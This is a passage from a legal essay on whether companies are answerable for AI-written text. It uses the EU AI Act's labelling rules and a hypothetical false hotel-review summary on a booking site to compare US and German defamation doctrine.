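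The other is an exemption for text that people have reviewed. A deployer can publish AI-written text on a matter of public interest without a label if somebody with relevant knowledge has examined its substance and checked its facts, and if a person or company holds editorial responsibility. A spell-check or a quick approval does not qualify, and the exemption lapses if AI makes substantive changes after the review. The responsible person must hold "ultimate legal responsibility over the publication" and should be easy for the public to identify. A company that relies on this exemption comes very close to declaring the text its own. Labelled text may still be the company's own too, because the company may have written the instructions, chosen the system and published the result.

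The labeling duty for text is also narrow. The European Commission does not regard a chatbot's news summary as published if only the user who asked for it can see it, whereas in defamation law one reader is enough. An AI Overview is harder to classify, because Google generates a new text for each search but may show much the same claim to many people. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, so the Court of Justice of the European Union would ultimately decide.

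### A false summary on a booking site

Suppose 40,000 people each view a hotel's page on a booking site once. Under the heading "Summary of guest reviews", a model has written, "Guests love the breakfast, but staff steal from the rooms." No guest wrote that. One guest reported that a thief took her bag on the beach and that the hotel's staff were kind to her. The page has no warning, and nobody has complained.

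If the summary appears by default and 60% of visitors read it, it has 24,000 readers. If it appears in a panel that only 3% of visitors open, it has 1,200. Suppose one reader in a hundred would have booked a room but goes elsewhere because of the summary, and each lost booking costs the hotel €150 in profit. The hotel then loses 240 bookings and €36,000 in profit with the default summary, and 12 bookings and €1,800 with the panel.

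The gap in losses might be smaller, because people who open a panel are probably more serious about booking. If 5% of them went elsewhere, the hotel would lose 60 bookings and €9,000, which is still only a quarter of the default loss. But the same model wrote the same sentence for the same page in both versions, so the number of readers affects the damages, not who the speaker is.

A general warning would probably prevent less harm than the panel. Nobody has tested whether hotel guests would react to a warning the way people did in the experiment with law school questions. If they did, 13,440 of the 24,000 default readers (56%) would accept the accusation without a warning, and 10,560 (44%) would accept it with one. With the panel and no warning, 672 people would accept it.

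The next table starts with the default summary and changes one thing at a time.

| Version | Republication rule | Adoptive-admission test | German test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default summary, neutral heading, no warning, no complaint | The site is the original publisher, because no guest made the claim | Weak evidence of adoption | The site's own statement on Munich's reasoning, less clear on Berlin's |
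| Optional panel | Same speaker, lower damages | No real change | Little change |
| Heading "Our verdict on this hotel" | Clearer that the site is speaking | Stronger evidence of adoption | Adoption likely |
| Note that AI summaries may contain mistakes | Little change | Weaker evidence of adoption | Little change on Munich's reasoning |
| Hotel complains and the site keeps the summary | Easier to prove fault | Stronger evidence if an employee checked the text and kept it | The site must at least compare the summary with the reviews |

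Under American defamation law, the neutral heading does little to help the site. It attributes the accusation to guests who never made it, so the site is not repeating an earlier statement, and Section 230 is a poor defense because no guest provided the information. The hotel would still have to prove fault, usually negligence. It could argue that automatically comparing the sentence with the reviews would have caught the error, and its case would be much stronger after a complaint.

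The adoptive-admission test would not matter in the hotel's own lawsuit, because the hotel believes the summary is false and would offer it only to show what the site published. It would matter if a guest's jewelry vanished from her room and she sued the site for continuing to sell rooms there, because she would want the jury to treat the summary as evidence that the staff steal. Under *Transbay*, she could argue that the site adopted the summary by using it to sell rooms, even without reading it. The site would reply that the text did not exist when it switched the feature on. The words "Our verdict on this hotel" would help her a good deal because they present the summary as the site's conclusion, while a warning would help the site.

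A German court would probably give the heading more weight than the warning. A reasonable reader of "Our verdict on this hotel" would conclude that the site had taken responsibility for the assessment. Even with the neutral heading, the sentence would be the site's own under the Munich court's reasoning, because no review contains it. The Berlin court's reasoning is hard to apply to a claim that no third party published.

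The outcome could be different if one guest had falsely written that a cleaner took her earrings. In the United States, Section 230 would probably protect a summary that accurately reported her accusation. It is less likely to protect "Staff steal from the rooms," because the site's system turned one guest's complaint about one cleaner into a claim about a general practice.

In Germany, the guest's review and the summary on the same page could fall under different rules. In 2015 the Federal Court of Justice held that a hotel review portal had not adopted a guest's claim about bedbugs, because the portal had neither edited the review's content nor checked whether it was true (I ZR 94/13). LG München I accepted that review portals do not have to check whether reviews are true until somebody reports a violation, but held that Google had adopted customers' complaints by rewording them. A booking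 site might therefore have to answer for a summary of the earrings story from the day it appeared, and for the review itself only after a complaint.

Unlike the perfume company in Berlin, the hotel could also sue under unfair competition law, because the booking site competes with hotels for bookings, as the portal in the 2015 case did.

### Would strict attribution end useful features?

The booking site might object that if it has to answer for every sentence, it will remove the summaries. Google made a similar argument in Munich without offering evidence, but there is a serious economic case for it. Suppose the summaries save potential guests time worth €5,000 a year and earn the site €500 in extra bookings, while their errors cost hotels €1,000. People as a whole are better off with the summaries. But if the site has to pay for every error however careful it was, it loses €500 a year and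 will remove them.

Treating the summary as the site's statement does not make the site pay for every error, because a hotel that wanted damages would still have to prove fault. The site can also keep most of the benefit with less risk by summarizing what guests thought of the breakfast, the noise and the location, and leaving accusations of crime to the reviews. But a traveler who needed a true warning about thefts would then have to read the reviews to find it.

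The objection is more convincing for German injunctions, which do not require fault. A company whose model writes new text for each visitor cannot be sure that a forbidden claim will never reappear in different wording, and it risks a fine if it does. Some companies may reasonably decide that a feature is not worth this risk. The Munich court considered but did not adopt a rule that the duty to check begins with a complaint. Such a rule would reduce the risk and still give the hotel some protection.

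A related objection is that strict attribution rewards companies that hide the AI. If courts treated the heading "Our AI's verdict" as a sign of adoption, the site could delete it and present the same text as ordinary page copy. But readers have even less reason to think that someone else wrote unlabeled text on a company's page, so hiding the AI would hurt the company under a test based on what readers conclude. It would make no difference under a test based on control. Where Article 50 requires disclosure, hiding the AI can also lead to a fine. Letting a label excuse the company would create a worse incentive, because a site could then print whatever it liked about a hotel and blame the software.

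Companies might also decide that it is safer not to examine the text they display. In the German clinic portal case, the operator became responsible for a review partly because it had examined the text. In 1995, a New York court similarly treated the online service Prodigy as a publisher partly because it moderated its message boards. Congress passed Section 230 the following year, partly in response.

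This is the best reason to attribute a system's text to the company that controls it, even if nobody there has read it. A booking site would then gain nothing by ignoring its summaries. Checking them against the reviews and removing unsupported accusations would leave it with fewer errors to answer for and better evidence that it had been careful.
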